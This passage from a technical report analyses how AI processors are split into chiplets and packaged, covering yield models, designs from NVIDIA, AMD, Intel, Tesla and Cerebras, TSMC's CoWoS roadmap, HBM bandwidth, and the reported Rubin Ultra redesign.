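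Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for processors made of several dies, use a common formula that allows for this:

**yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ c)^(−c)**

A smaller *c* means stronger clustering. With *c* = 3, the two yields become 49% and 69%, so clustering slightly weakens the case for splitting.

Spare units weaken it much more. A GPU consists largely of identical processing blocks, and the designer can switch off a faulty one. The H100 die has 144 blocks, of which NVIDIA enables 132. NVIDIA's Vera CPU uses 88 of the 91 cores on its die (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). If three quarters of the example processor consists of such blocks, and it still works with two of them faulty (one on each die if it is split), the yield rises to 80% for the single die and 87% for each half.

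The links between the dies also take up space, which Feng and Ma assume is 10% of each die, based on AMD's server CPUs. The table shows how these corrections change the amount of wafer needed for each working processor.

| Assumptions | One die (mm² of wafer) | Two dies (mm² of wafer) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple yield formula | 1,780 | 1,190 |
| Links take up 10% of each die | 1,780 | 1,370 |
| Links, and 2% of attachments fail | 1,820 | 1,420 |
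| Spare blocks, no links | 1,000 | 920 |
| Spare blocks and links | 1,000 | 1,050 |

With spare blocks and links, splitting uses slightly more silicon than it saves. Better yield is therefore a weak reason to split a mature GPU, but a stronger one early in the life of a process, when defects are more common, or for a design with few repeated parts.

Splitting can also waste part of each exposure. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, a die of 25 by 32 millimeters nearly fills the field. If its designer splits it into two chiplets of 13.5 by 32 millimeters, they don't fit side by side in the field's 26-millimeter width. The machine then has to expose each chiplet separately, which takes about twice as many exposures per processor.

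### Testing and assembly

Tests before assembly miss some bad dies, so *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) counts the bad dies that pass along with the good ones. If 90% of the dies on a wafer work and the test misses 5% of the bad ones, about one in 180 of the dies that pass is bad. A package with 16 dies that passed then has an 8% chance of containing at least one bad die.

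Assembly losses grow in the same way. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, 98% of packages with two dies work, but only 62% of those with 47 do. A failed attachment also destroys the good dies already in the package. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) estimates that at 99% success, packaging a 60-chiplet AI processor costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single die. With nearly perfect attachment, which TSMC has reported, the ratio falls to 1.28.

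Feng and Ma checked their model against AMD's CPUs and confirmed that chiplets could cut the cost of the dies by up to half. However, AMD's comparison had left out packaging, which made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core version. They also found that going from three chiplets to five saves little more, and that a split 5-nanometer design of 800 square millimeters recovers its extra design costs only after about two million units. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, finds that the best chiplet size depends on the process, its maturity and the cost of assembly.

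### Older processes for some parts

Chiplets also let a designer use the newest process only where it helps. SRAM and the circuits that drive links to other chips shrink slowly from one process to the next, so keeping them on an older one lowers the cost per wafer and gives up little density. In one of Feng and Ma's examples, moving a shared central die from a 7-nanometer to a 14-nanometer process cut total cost by more than 10%.

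Designers have split AI processors for different combinations of these reasons. The table leaves out memory and lists link speeds as reported by the companies or the press.

| Processor | Dies | Process | Link between dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 2 compute | TSMC 4NP | 10 TB/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2 compute, plus input/output | TSMC 3 nm for compute | — |
| AMD MI300X | 8 compute, 4 input/output | N5 and N6 | — |
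| AMD MI355X | 8 compute, 2 input/output | N3P and N6 | 5.5 TB/s between input/output dies |
| AMD MI450 family | 12 compute and input/output | N2 and N3P | — |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 16 compute, 8 cache, 2 base, 2 link | N5, Intel 7 and N7 | 2.6 TB/s to compute tiles |
| Tesla Dojo training tile | 25 compute | TSMC 7 nm | 4 TB/s per die edge |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | TSMC 5 nm | — |

### NVIDIA: two large dies as one GPU

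NVIDIA split its processor mainly to get more silicon. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on two dies, compared with 80 billion on the H100's single die. Its 4NP process belongs to the same family as the H100's 4N, so most of the increase came from the second die rather than higher density. A design flaw lowered yields and delayed volume shipments in 2024 until NVIDIA changed a mask. Blackwell then became the company's main AI product.

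Software treats the two dies as a single GPU. For this to work well, each die must read the other's memory without much delay. Blackwell's memory supplies 8 terabytes per second in total, with half of the memory attached to each die. If both dies read evenly from all the memory, half of the data, or 4 terabytes per second, has to cross the link between them. The link can carry up to 10 terabytes per second, which leaves room for other traffic.

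Rubin also has two dies at the reticle limit, but its memory supplies up to 22 terabytes per second. If each die read evenly from all of the memory, half of that traffic, 11 terabytes per second, would cross the link between the dies, which is more than Blackwell's link could carry. Rubin therefore needs a faster link or software that keeps data close to the die that uses it. NVIDIA describes the memory system as "localized" and recommends programming methods that take the location of data into account.

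Chu and colleagues report that Rubin moves its external links to separate chiplets, one for the link to the CPU and a larger one for links to other GPUs. This leaves more of each compute die for arithmetic. If NVIDIA's count of 336 billion transistors includes these chiplets, the compute dies could be less dense than the 196 million transistors per square millimeter calculated earlier. NVIDIA announced four compute dies per package for a later version, Rubin Ultra, but has reportedly changed that plan.

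When a GPU package contains two compute dies, "GPU" can mean either the package or a single die. In 2025 NVIDIA began counting each compute die as a GPU and renamed its planned Rubin rack NVL144. It went back to counting packages, and to the name NVL72, shortly before presenting the platform in January 2026. The number of dies in the rack stayed the same, but the speed per GPU would have been half as high under the NVL144 count.

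### AMD: new compute dies on older foundations

AMD splits its processors for all three reasons. The MI300X of 2023 has eight compute dies on TSMC's N5, stacked on four larger dies on the older N6. The lower dies hold a shared cache and the links to memory and other chips. Each compute die covers only about 115 square millimeters, so at 0.1 defects per square centimeter almost 90% would have no defect. AMD also enables only 38 of the 40 processing units on each compute die.

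In the MI350 family, AMD moved the compute dies to N3P but kept the lower dies on N6. It also replaced the four lower dies with two larger ones, so less data crosses between dies and fewer link circuits are needed. N6 was mature by then, which made larger dies less risky. The MI450 family uses N2 for the compute dies and N3P for the lower dies. AMD planned the first shipments for the second half of 2026.

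The MI300A, a version of the MI300 with CPU dies in the same package, powers El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking, listed El Capitan second in June 2026, at 1.81 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic. The MI300A is a useful comparison for Ponte Vecchio because both processors' compute dies use TSMC's N5.

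### Intel's Ponte Vecchio

Intel designed the Ponte Vecchio GPU for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Intel advertised 47 tiles made on five processes. TechPowerUp's *Intel Details Ponte Vecchio Accelerator* (2022) lists 16 compute tiles, 8 cache tiles, 2 base tiles, 2 link tiles, 8 memory stacks and 11 small silicon bridges. Another 16 blank tiles only conduct heat. The tiles form two mirror-image stacks, each on a base of 646 square millimeters. The package holds 3,100 square millimeters of silicon, according to BINUS University's *Behind Intel’s HPC Chip that Will Pierce the Exascale Barrier*, a copy of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

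Intel delivered most of the speed it had promised, but late.

| | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tiles | Intel's own 7 nm process | TSMC N5 |
| Availability | Late 2021 or early 2022 | First shipments in 2022, Aurora open to all users in January 2025 |
| 32-bit speed per GPU | 45 trillion operations per second, on early silicon | 44 trillion (median) |
| Aurora's peak, 64-bit | Over 2 exaflops | 1.98 rated, 1.01 measured |
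| Aurora's place in history | First exascale supercomputer | Passed one exaflop in 2024, two years after Frontier |

Notebookcheck reported the original plan for the compute tiles and the launch, eeNews Europe gave the early speed figure, and HotHardware's *Massive Intel Ponte Vecchio 7nm Xe-HPC GPU Confirmed With 47 Tiles* described Aurora as the first exascale machine. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), written by the machine's engineers, reports the measured GPU speeds. The machine reached its measured 1.01 exaflops using 87% of its nodes.

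Aurora's GPUs run well below the speed their circuits allow. Each can do 32,768 operations per clock cycle in 64-bit arithmetic, or 52 trillion per second at the maximum clock of 1.6 GHz. Allen and colleagues measured 29 trillion. In 16-bit arithmetic, the format more relevant to training, they measured about 420 trillion, half the 839 trillion that the same calculation gives. Power is a likely reason, because the clock adjusts to keep each GPU within its sustained limit of 500 watts.

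El Capitan does about 61 billion operations per second per watt, and Aurora does 26 billion, based on Tom's Hardware's power figure for Aurora. Both have N5 compute dies, so the gap must come from something else, such as the arithmetic circuits, the older Intel 7 base tiles or the rest of the system. AMD's design also has far fewer pieces, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of pieces.

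Splitting the processor may have saved the project. When Intel's own process was not ready, the company could turn to TSMC for the compute tiles and still use Intel 7 for the base. Moving a single-die design to TSMC would have required a new layout for the whole chip. But the delays were still long enough for competitors to catch up. insideHPC's *Intel Architecture Day* (2021) already described both the GPU and Aurora as delayed in August 2021.

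In March 2023 Intel canceled Rialto Bridge, the planned successor to Ponte Vecchio, according to insideHPC's *Intel Alters HPC-AI Roadmap* (2023). A year later it stopped looking for new Ponte Vecchio customers, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Ponte Vecchio Spaceship GPU No Longer Hunting New Clusters*. In January 2025 Intel decided to use the next replacement, Falcon Shores, only as an internal test chip and not to sell it.

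Aurora still runs, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranked it fourth in June 2026. Intel has also used it to train language models. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token, on 4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the 90-day run in the first section. They also tested a 220-billion-parameter model on up to 12,288 stacks, a tenth of the machine. At that scale, each stack ran at about 90% of its speed in the smallest test.

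### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla joined more silicon than Intel did. It designed the Dojo supercomputer, which it first spoke about in 2019, to train the neural networks behind its driver-assistance software. Dojo's D1 processor is a 645-square-millimeter die made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process. A *training tile* joins 25 of these dies in a five-by-five grid. Their combined area is 16,100 square millimeters, almost 19 times the area of a full exposure. Tesla tested the dies before assembly, so it did not need a flawless piece of silicon that large.

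The tile is rated at 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and uses about 15 kilowatts. Nine H100s match that rating using 6.3 kilowatts, not counting the rest of their servers. Part of the difference comes from the H100's newer manufacturing process.

In 2021 Tesla promised a system of 120 tiles, or 3,000 dies, with a speed of 1.1 exaflops. In 2022 it planned to finish the first one in early 2023, but production did not start until mid-2023. In July 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected Dojo to provide as much training capacity as about 8,000 H100s by the end of that year. Matching that many H100s would take about 22,000 D1 dies at their rated speed. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reignites the Dojo 3 project as Tesla promises faster chips*, the first Dojo soon fell behind NVIDIA's systems, and Tesla canceled the second before completing it.

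Musk ended the project in August 2025. In posts that TechNews reproduces, he wrote that it made no sense to "divide its resources and scale two quite different AI chip designs", and he called the second generation an evolutionary dead end. He expected Tesla's other processor, designed for its cars and robots, to be good enough for training. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Reboots Tesla’s Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI*, Tesla planned to rely more on NVIDIA and AMD, and several Dojo engineers left to form a startup.

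Five months later, in January 2026, Musk said that work on Dojo 3 would restart because the design of the car processor, AI5, was "in good shape", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Reboots Dojo After Musk’s ‘Hardcore’ AI Breakthrough* (2026). He described the new chip as being for AI computing in space. Tesla's November 2026 roadmap, covered in ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), lists Dojo 3 as a chip for training and the AI5 and AI6, now renamed SI5 and SI6, as chips for running finished models. But Musk has also said that Tesla's training clusters will be among the first places to use AI5, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026). Dojo 3 is still a plan, and Tesla has not publicly committed to using the 25-die tile for it.

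### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras, a Californian company, makes one processor from a wafer instead of cutting it into dies. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, is a square with an area of 46,225 mm², 54 times the reticle limit. TSMC prints the same pattern in every exposure field and adds wires across the narrow gaps where a saw would normally cut. These wires are much coarser than the finest ones in a transistor layer, so aligning them is easier than stitching a High-NA pattern.

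At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer-sized chip has 46 defects on average, and by the simple formula the chance of having none is about 10⁻²⁰. Cerebras solves this by building about 970,000 very small cores, enabling 900,000 of them, and routing data around the faulty ones. Each core covers roughly 0.05 square millimeters, so 46 defects would disable only a tiny part of the chip.

The wafer-scale design can't mix processes, so Cerebras has to make the memory on the same expensive process as the arithmetic circuits, even though SRAM barely shrinks with newer processes. From the 7-nanometer WSE-2 to the 5-nanometer WSE-3, the number of transistors rose from 2.6 to 4 trillion, but memory rose only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. A single Rubin package has 288 gigabytes of HBM, though the wafer's memory is far faster to read.

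That capacity is too small for training most language models. Vooturi and colleagues calculate that a common training method needs at least 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 208 gigabytes. Cerebras keeps the parameters in separate memory units and streams them to the wafer one layer at a time. In 2023 it trained a public family of models of up to 13 billion parameters on 16 wafers of the previous generation. This showed that streaming works, although the models were small even for that year.

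### The price of crossing between dies

Sending a bit to another die takes more energy than sending it to a neighboring circuit, because the connection is longer and needs its own transmitter and receiver. UCIe, an industry standard for chiplet links, has a target of about 0.25–0.5 picojoules per bit. If Blackwell's link is in that range, running it at its full 10 terabytes per second, or 80 trillion bits per second, takes 20–40 watts, a few percent of the package's 1,000–1,400 watts.

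Moving a 16-bit number between dies takes 4–8 picojoules at this rate, several times the 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply-add in Dally's older figures. Splitting a processor therefore adds little to the energy of a computation only if each number that crosses between dies is used in many multiplications, as it is in large matrix operations.

Software can reduce the traffic by keeping data near the circuits that use it, but programmers or their tools then have to track where the data is. The GPUs in Frontier, AMD's MI250X, have two compute dies that appear to programs as two separate GPUs. Aurora's software can treat Ponte Vecchio's two stacks as one device, but Allen and colleagues report that the AI libraries work best when each stack is a separate device. Each device then has 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, so programs have to divide large models into smaller pieces. The problem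 was greater on Dojo, because a whole training tile had only about 11 gigabytes of SRAM and reached its larger memory through separate processors at the edge.

Matrix multiplication suits this kind of planning because its data moves in a predictable order. General-purpose programs are less regular, and for them NVIDIA's Vera CPU keeps all 88 cores on one large die rather than splitting them up. Its memory controllers and external links are on separate chiplets. NVIDIA says that avoiding die boundaries between cores keeps delays consistent and lets the CPU sustain over 90% of its peak memory bandwidth under load.

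## Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

The dies of a split processor exchange data with one another and with memory through wiring in the package. A die mounted directly on an ordinary substrate connects to it through solder bumps about 130 micrometers (µm) apart. On a CoWoS interposer, the bumps are 40–45 µm apart, so eight to ten times as many fit in the same area. These spacings come from *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a review of the packaging industry's main annual conference.

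### How TSMC builds a CoWoS package

TSMC has made CoWoS packages since 2012. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the work goes roughly as follows.

1. TSMC prints layers of fine copper wiring on a silicon wafer that has no transistors. It also makes vertical connections through the silicon, called *through-silicon vias*, which carry power and signals to the underside. This wafer will become the interposers.
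2. A memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, on a *base die* that handles communication with the processor. Through-silicon vias connect the layers. The result is one HBM stack.
3. TSMC solders tested processor dies and finished HBM stacks side by side onto the interposer wafer.
4. It fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into separate interposers, each with its own set of chips.
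5. It solders each interposer to a substrate through larger bumps. The substrate spreads the connections out until they are far enough apart for a circuit board.

TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* describes CoWoS as a *chip-last* process because TSMC makes the interposer's wiring before attaching the chips. TSMC can therefore discard a faulty interposer without wasting expensive chips on it.

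### Interposers and bridges

A silicon interposer too large to pattern in one exposure must be stitched together from several. TSMC's *CoWoS®* lists a maximum size of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimeters, for CoWoS-S. For larger packages, the company recommends interposers made of polymer and copper. These are cheaper, and their flexibility reduces strain on the solder joints, but their wires and the gaps between them must be at least 2 µm wide.

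Most of the CoWoS-L interposer is polymer, but TSMC embeds small silicon *bridges* under the places where two dies meet or a die meets its memory. The wires on a bridge are less than 1 µm wide. Only the short, crowded connections need such fine wiring, so the silicon can be small and TSMC can use the same bridge design in several products. CoWoS-L has been in volume production since 2024.

Intel's EMIB packages use silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of an interposer, and the dies sit directly on top. Power had to flow around older EMIB bridges, but the newest version, EMIB-T, has through-silicon vias that carry it straight up through the bridge. According to Intel figures reported by Ahmad and colleagues, this reduces voltage loss in the package by 68–80%. Intel has also tested bumps about 35 µm apart, compared with 45 µm in its current products, which fits 65% more of them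 into the same area. It is now trying 25 µm. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

Without an interposer, Intel also doesn't have to build its packages on round wafers. TSMC makes even its polymer interposers on wafers 300 millimeters across. A square interposer with an area of 14 reticles would measure about 110 millimeters on each side, and only three would fit on a wafer, covering about half of it. A rectangular panel of 510 by 515 millimeters, a size that substrate makers already use, would hold 16 and leave about a quarter of its area unused. TSMC is developing a panel version, called CoPoS, but *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议，SemiAnalysis称“英伟达份额正被侵蚀*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts mass production of CoPoS in late 2028 or early 2029.

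Ahmad and colleagues consider Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative to TSMC's CoWoS for large AI processors, but they think it is still behind. TSMC already builds capacitors into its interposers to steady the supply voltage, and it is further along than Intel in putting voltage regulators inside the package.

### Stacked dies and wafer-sized packages

TSMC stacks one die on top of another using a method called SoIC. Its densest form uses *hybrid bonding*, which needs no solder. The foundry polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them until the copper pads on each side fuse. According to SemiWiki, TSMC makes these connections 6 µm apart in production. At that spacing, about 56 times as many connections fit in the same area as with solder bumps 45 µm apart.

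The surfaces have to be extremely clean, because a single particle can hold the two dies apart. High temperatures can damage finished chips, so manufacturers want to bond at lower temperatures. Intel tested bonding at 175 and 200°C, and about 60% of the connections worked in two of three samples. Intel called this figure a lower bound because its test structures and probes had limitations.

TSMC can combine SoIC and CoWoS by bonding two dies into a stack and then placing the stack on an interposer as if it were one die. TSMC plans to stack one A14 die on another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as a stack of two N2 dies.

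SoW-X, short for *system-on-wafer*, extends packaging to the size of a whole wafer. TSMC plans a 40-reticle version, about 34,000 square millimeters in area, for 2029. It joins separate dies, like Tesla's training tile and unlike Cerebras's processor.

| Method | What connects the dies | Spacing of connections | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | Silicon interposer | 40–45 µm | Up to 3.3 reticles |
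| CoWoS-L | Polymer interposer with silicon bridges | 40–45 µm | 5.5 reticles now |
| Intel EMIB-T | Silicon bridges in the substrate | 45 µm, later 35 and 25 | Over 6 reticles now |
| SoIC | Copper pads fused face to face | 6 µm | One die on another |
| SoW-X | Wafer-sized package | — | 40 reticles in 2029 |

### TSMC's roadmap and the 48-fold claim

TSMC plans to enlarge its CoWoS packages almost every year.

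| Year | Interposer (reticles) | Area (mm²) | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 | up to 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,000 | 24 |

TSMC says the 2028 package will hold about 10 large compute dies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives 20 compute dies stacked in 3D. The two figures are consistent if each of the 10 positions holds a stack of two dies.

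Intel's plans are similar. Its *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* gives targets for EMIB-T packages of over 8 reticles in 2026 and over 12 by 2028. Intel's 12-reticle concept has 12 reticles of silicon, while TSMC's sizes include the gaps between dies, so the two companies' 2028 targets are closer in silicon area than in stated size.

By 2029, TSMC expects a package to hold 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package of 2024. It assumes that the older package has two dies made on N7 and the newer one has 24 dies made on A14, with four times the density:

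**(24 ÷ 2) × 4 = 48**

The factor of 12 comes only from using more silicon. An interposer of 14 reticles or slightly more could not hold 24 dies side by side if all 24 were close to the reticle limit, so TSMC must be counting stacks of two. The number of positions on the interposer then rises sixfold, from 2 to 12, and stacking two dies in each position doubles the number of dies.

The factor of four matches the density gains TSMC had earlier announced for N5, N3E, N2 and A14, which multiply to 1.84 × 1.6 × 1.15 × 1.2 ≈ 4.1, although the first two figures are for logic and the last two for a whole chip. If N5's gain was 1.52-fold, as Angstronomics measured, instead of 1.84-fold, the product would be 3.4.

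Starting from N7 also makes the gain look larger. N7 was two generations old by 2024, and NVIDIA made that year's Blackwell on 4NP, a relative of N5. From N5 to A14, TSMC's promised gains total only about 2.2 times. The second layer may also not be used entirely for compute. Tom's Hardware points out that the lower die of a stack tends to overheat, and that many designers use it for cache. The table shows how the claim changes with N5 as the starting point and with cache in the second layer.

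| Comparison with the 2029 package | Positions | Compute layers | Density | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two N7 dies (TSMC's claim) | 6× | 2× | 4× | 48× |
| Two N7 dies, cache in the lower layer | 6× | 1× | 4× | 24× |
| Two Blackwell dies | 6× | 2× | 2.2× | 26× |
| Two Blackwell dies, cache in the lower layer | 6× | 1× | 2.2× | 13× |

In every row, the extra silicon contributes more than the denser process. But 24 dies take up the same number of wafers in one package as in 12 packages of two. If the supply of wafers is fixed, a larger package raises the peak rate per chip in the training-compute identity and lowers the number of chips by the same factor. A developer gains mainly because dies in the same package can exchange data faster, and with less energy, than dies in different packages. That can raise utilization, but it doesn't add arithmetic units.

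### Power, heat and cost

The 2029 package would also need far more power than today's. It would have 12 times as many dies as Rubin, which has two dies made on a 3-nanometer process. If TSMC achieves the density it promises, about 1.4 times Rubin's, the package would have roughly 17 times as many transistors. Moving from N3E to A14 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 1.8–2.0, so at the same clock speed the package would draw eight to nine times as much power as Rubin.

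If Rubin drew only 1,400 watts, the highest power limit of any Blackwell package, the 2029 package would need 12–13 kilowatts. Supplied at 0.75 volts, it would draw at least 16,000 amperes. TSMC and Intel are working on voltage regulators inside the package, which would let power enter at a higher voltage and therefore a lower current.

TSMC has tested how much heat it can remove from a large package with a 3.3-reticle interposer, four heater dies and eight HBM stacks. Ahmad and colleagues report the results with water at 40°C.

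| Cooling method | Heat removed |
|---|---|
| Metal lid under a liquid-cooled plate | 1.9–2.3 kW |
| Liquid-cooled plate without a lid | 2.5–3.0 kW |
| Water flowing between tiny silicon pillars on the dies | up to 5.3 kW |

With the first two methods, pumping more than about 4 liters a minute did little to improve cooling, because the heat still had to pass through a layer of paste or similar material between the silicon and the metal. TSMC avoided that layer by etching the pillars into the backs of the dies, but it had to develop new sealants to keep the water in as the package bends.

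If its capacity scales with area, the plate without a lid would remove 11–13 kilowatts at 14 reticles, about what the 2029 package might need. But this calculation assumes the heat comes from a single layer. In a stack, heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one, so the lower die could overheat even if the cooler could handle the total.

Microsoft cut water channels into a working NVIDIA GPU, which reduced the GPU's resistance to heat flow by 51–60%. The resistance of the memory stacks, which still had an ordinary cold plate, fell by only 27–37%. In six months of tests, Microsoft recorded 9 possible blockages in about 4,370 observations.

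Tom's Hardware expects these packages to cost about ten times as much as high-end packages from the mid-2020s. If so, a package with 26 times as many transistors as Blackwell would give a buyer about 2.6 times as many transistors per dollar. The cost figure is a journalist's estimate for a product that nobody has designed yet, so it is only a rough guide.

### Memory bandwidth

The package also determines how fast data can reach the processor. The rate is

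**memory bandwidth = stacks × interface width × pin speed**

The *interface width* is the number of data connections, or pins, on each stack, and the *pin speed* is the number of bits each of them carries per second. JEDEC, the organization that sets memory standards, published the standard for HBM4 in April 2025. It specifies 2,048 pins, twice as many as HBM3, at up to 8 gigabits per second. A processor with eight such stacks has

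8 × 2,048 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.31 × 10¹⁴ bits per second

or 16.4 terabytes per second, at 8 bits to the byte.

Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, and NVIDIA rates its memory bandwidth at 19.2 terabytes per second, down from an original 22. The formula gives the pin speed required for this bandwidth. For comparison, Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* lists AMD's MI455X, a member of the MI450 family, with 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If its stacks hold 36 gigabytes each, as Rubin's do, the MI455X has 12 stacks.

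| Processor | Stacks | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Pin speed needed (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stacks at the HBM4 standard | 8 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Rubin, current rating | 8 | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Rubin, original rating | 8 | 22 | 10.7 |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 23.3 | 7.6 |

NVIDIA needs memory that runs 17% faster than the standard. AMD gets more bandwidth than NVIDIA from memory that could run slightly slower than the standard, because it uses four more stacks. The extra stacks take up space on the interposer, and stacks are in short supply.

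Memory capacity is the number of stacks times the number of dies per stack times the capacity of each die. HBM4 allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, each holding 3 or 4 gigabytes, so Rubin's 36 gigabytes per stack must be 12 dies of 3 gigabytes. Bandwidth doesn't depend on the number of dies per stack, because all the dies in a stack share the same pins. A designer who is short of memory dies can therefore use shorter stacks and, in principle, keep the full bandwidth.

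Wider interfaces also take up space on the processor. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that circuits for communicating with HBM occupy about 16% of the Rubin GPU's die area. NVIDIA has announced that Feynman, a later GPU, will use *custom HBM*, in which the base die under the memory takes over some of this work. Marvell, a chip designer, says its custom base die shrinks the processor's HBM interface circuits by about 60%. On a die like Rubin's, that would free nearly 10% of the area, about half the density gain TSMC promises from N2 to A14, a full process generation.

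According to TSMC's roadmap, a package with 24 stacks of HBM5E in 2029 should have up to 34 times the bandwidth of a 2024 package with eight stacks of HBM3. Since it has only three times as many stacks, each stack has to be about 11 times as fast. HBM4's wider interface accounts for a factor of two, and the rest would have to come from even wider interfaces and faster pins. Even if memory makers manage this, bandwidth would grow by less than TSMC's 48-fold increase in transistors.

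Faster memory is harder to connect. Samsung estimates that HBM4E, the next version, could need twice as many layers of interposer wiring as HBM3E and 86% more power. Heat is also a problem because HBM sits next to the hottest part of the package. Samsung considers today's cooling acceptable for stacks of 16 dies but expects stacks of 20 or 24 to need new methods. It tested hybrid bonding, which replaces the solder between the memory dies, in a package much like Blackwell. With liquid cooling, hybrid bonding reduced the stacks' total resistance to heat flow by 7.7%, enough to let the package draw about 4% more power.

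### Warping and yield

Silicon expands much less than a polymer substrate when heated. Soldering takes place at about 260°C, so a large package bends while it is hot and can bend again as it cools. If it bends far enough, some of the bumps no longer touch their contacts.

Lightmatter, a company that makes optical links between chips, measured warping on an interposer of about 2,100 square millimeters, or 2.5 reticles. The package was 59 µm out of flat at soldering temperature and 56 µm after cooling, with bumps 176 µm apart. Lightmatter had to hold the substrate flat with magnets, after which more than 95% of its assemblies worked electrically. Intel showed a test package 240 millimeters square, which is the area of 67 reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw that the sample at Intel's booth was severely warped.

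Glass cores could keep substrates flatter than polymer cores do. Two packaging companies, Amkor and STATS ChipPAC, measured 30–40% less warping with glass. But glass tends to crack at its cut edges, and in one STATS ChipPAC experiment every package without a protective edge coating failed.

TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said at a company event in May 2026 that the yield of 5.5-reticle CoWoS, the company's current size, was above 98%. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reported this figure and cited press reports that put the yield of Intel's EMIB-T at about 90%. A manufacturer would need about 102 sets of dies and memory to make 100 working packages at TSMC's yield, and about 111 at Intel's.

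However, the two percentages measure different things. *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* describes the 90% as a yield from validating a technology still in development. Kuo called it a good result for that stage, but warned that getting from 90% to 98% would be harder than reaching 90%. TSMC's figure is for packages in production, but TSMC has not said which failures it counts.

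A 98% yield at 5.5 reticles does not guarantee the same yield at larger sizes. If failures rose in proportion to area, the yield would be about 95% at 14 reticles and 86% at 40. Warping could make the real yields lower, because the edges of a wider package with the same curvature lie further from flat.

### The Rubin Ultra redesign

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin Ultra seem to have run into this limit. In March 2026 the company presented it as a 2027 package with four compute dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E, twice as many of each as Rubin. At the proportions of TSMC's 14-reticle design, such a package would need an interposer of about 7 reticles, more than the 5.5 that TSMC now makes in volume.

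On June 29, SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA had canceled the four-die design because of "manufacturing execution concerns" and replaced it with a design half the size and with about half the performance. Exame's *Nvidia cancela versão mais ambiciosa de próximo chip de IA, diz site* (2026) reproduces the post. Critics didn't dispute that the design had changed, but replied that the change had been common knowledge since March. Some accused SemiAnalysis of bias against NVIDIA.

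The evidence for the cause is weaker. Exame attributes the warping explanation to SemiAnalysis, but Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* says that SemiAnalysis gave no reason, and itself presents warping only as a suspicion. 龙 traces the explanation to another research firm, Global Semi Research. It fits what Intel and Lightmatter have seen in large packages, but NVIDIA has confirmed neither the explanation nor the cancellation. For *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, Tom's Hardware asked NVIDIA about a related report of a delay, and NVIDIA answered only "Our roadmap is intact".

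That August article adds indirect support for a smaller design. NVIDIA was reportedly testing versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory, down from the 1 terabyte it had shown in March. Eight stacks of eight dies would hold exactly those amounts, at 3 or 4 gigabytes per die. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that NVIDIA was moving from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of eight. The shorter stacks would use a third fewer memory dies but keep the same number of pins.

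NVIDIA has not given up on four dies. In November it announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific computing planned for 2028, with more than 50,000 CUDA cores (NVIDIA's basic arithmetic units). Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so Rubin HPC needs at least four such dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) makes the same inference. If the dies share one package, NVIDIA will have delayed the four-die design by about a year.

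A smaller Rubin Ultra doesn't necessarily give developers less computing power. NVIDIA can put the same dies into twice as many packages, but more of the traffic between the dies then travels over slower links.

### Shortages of packaging and memory

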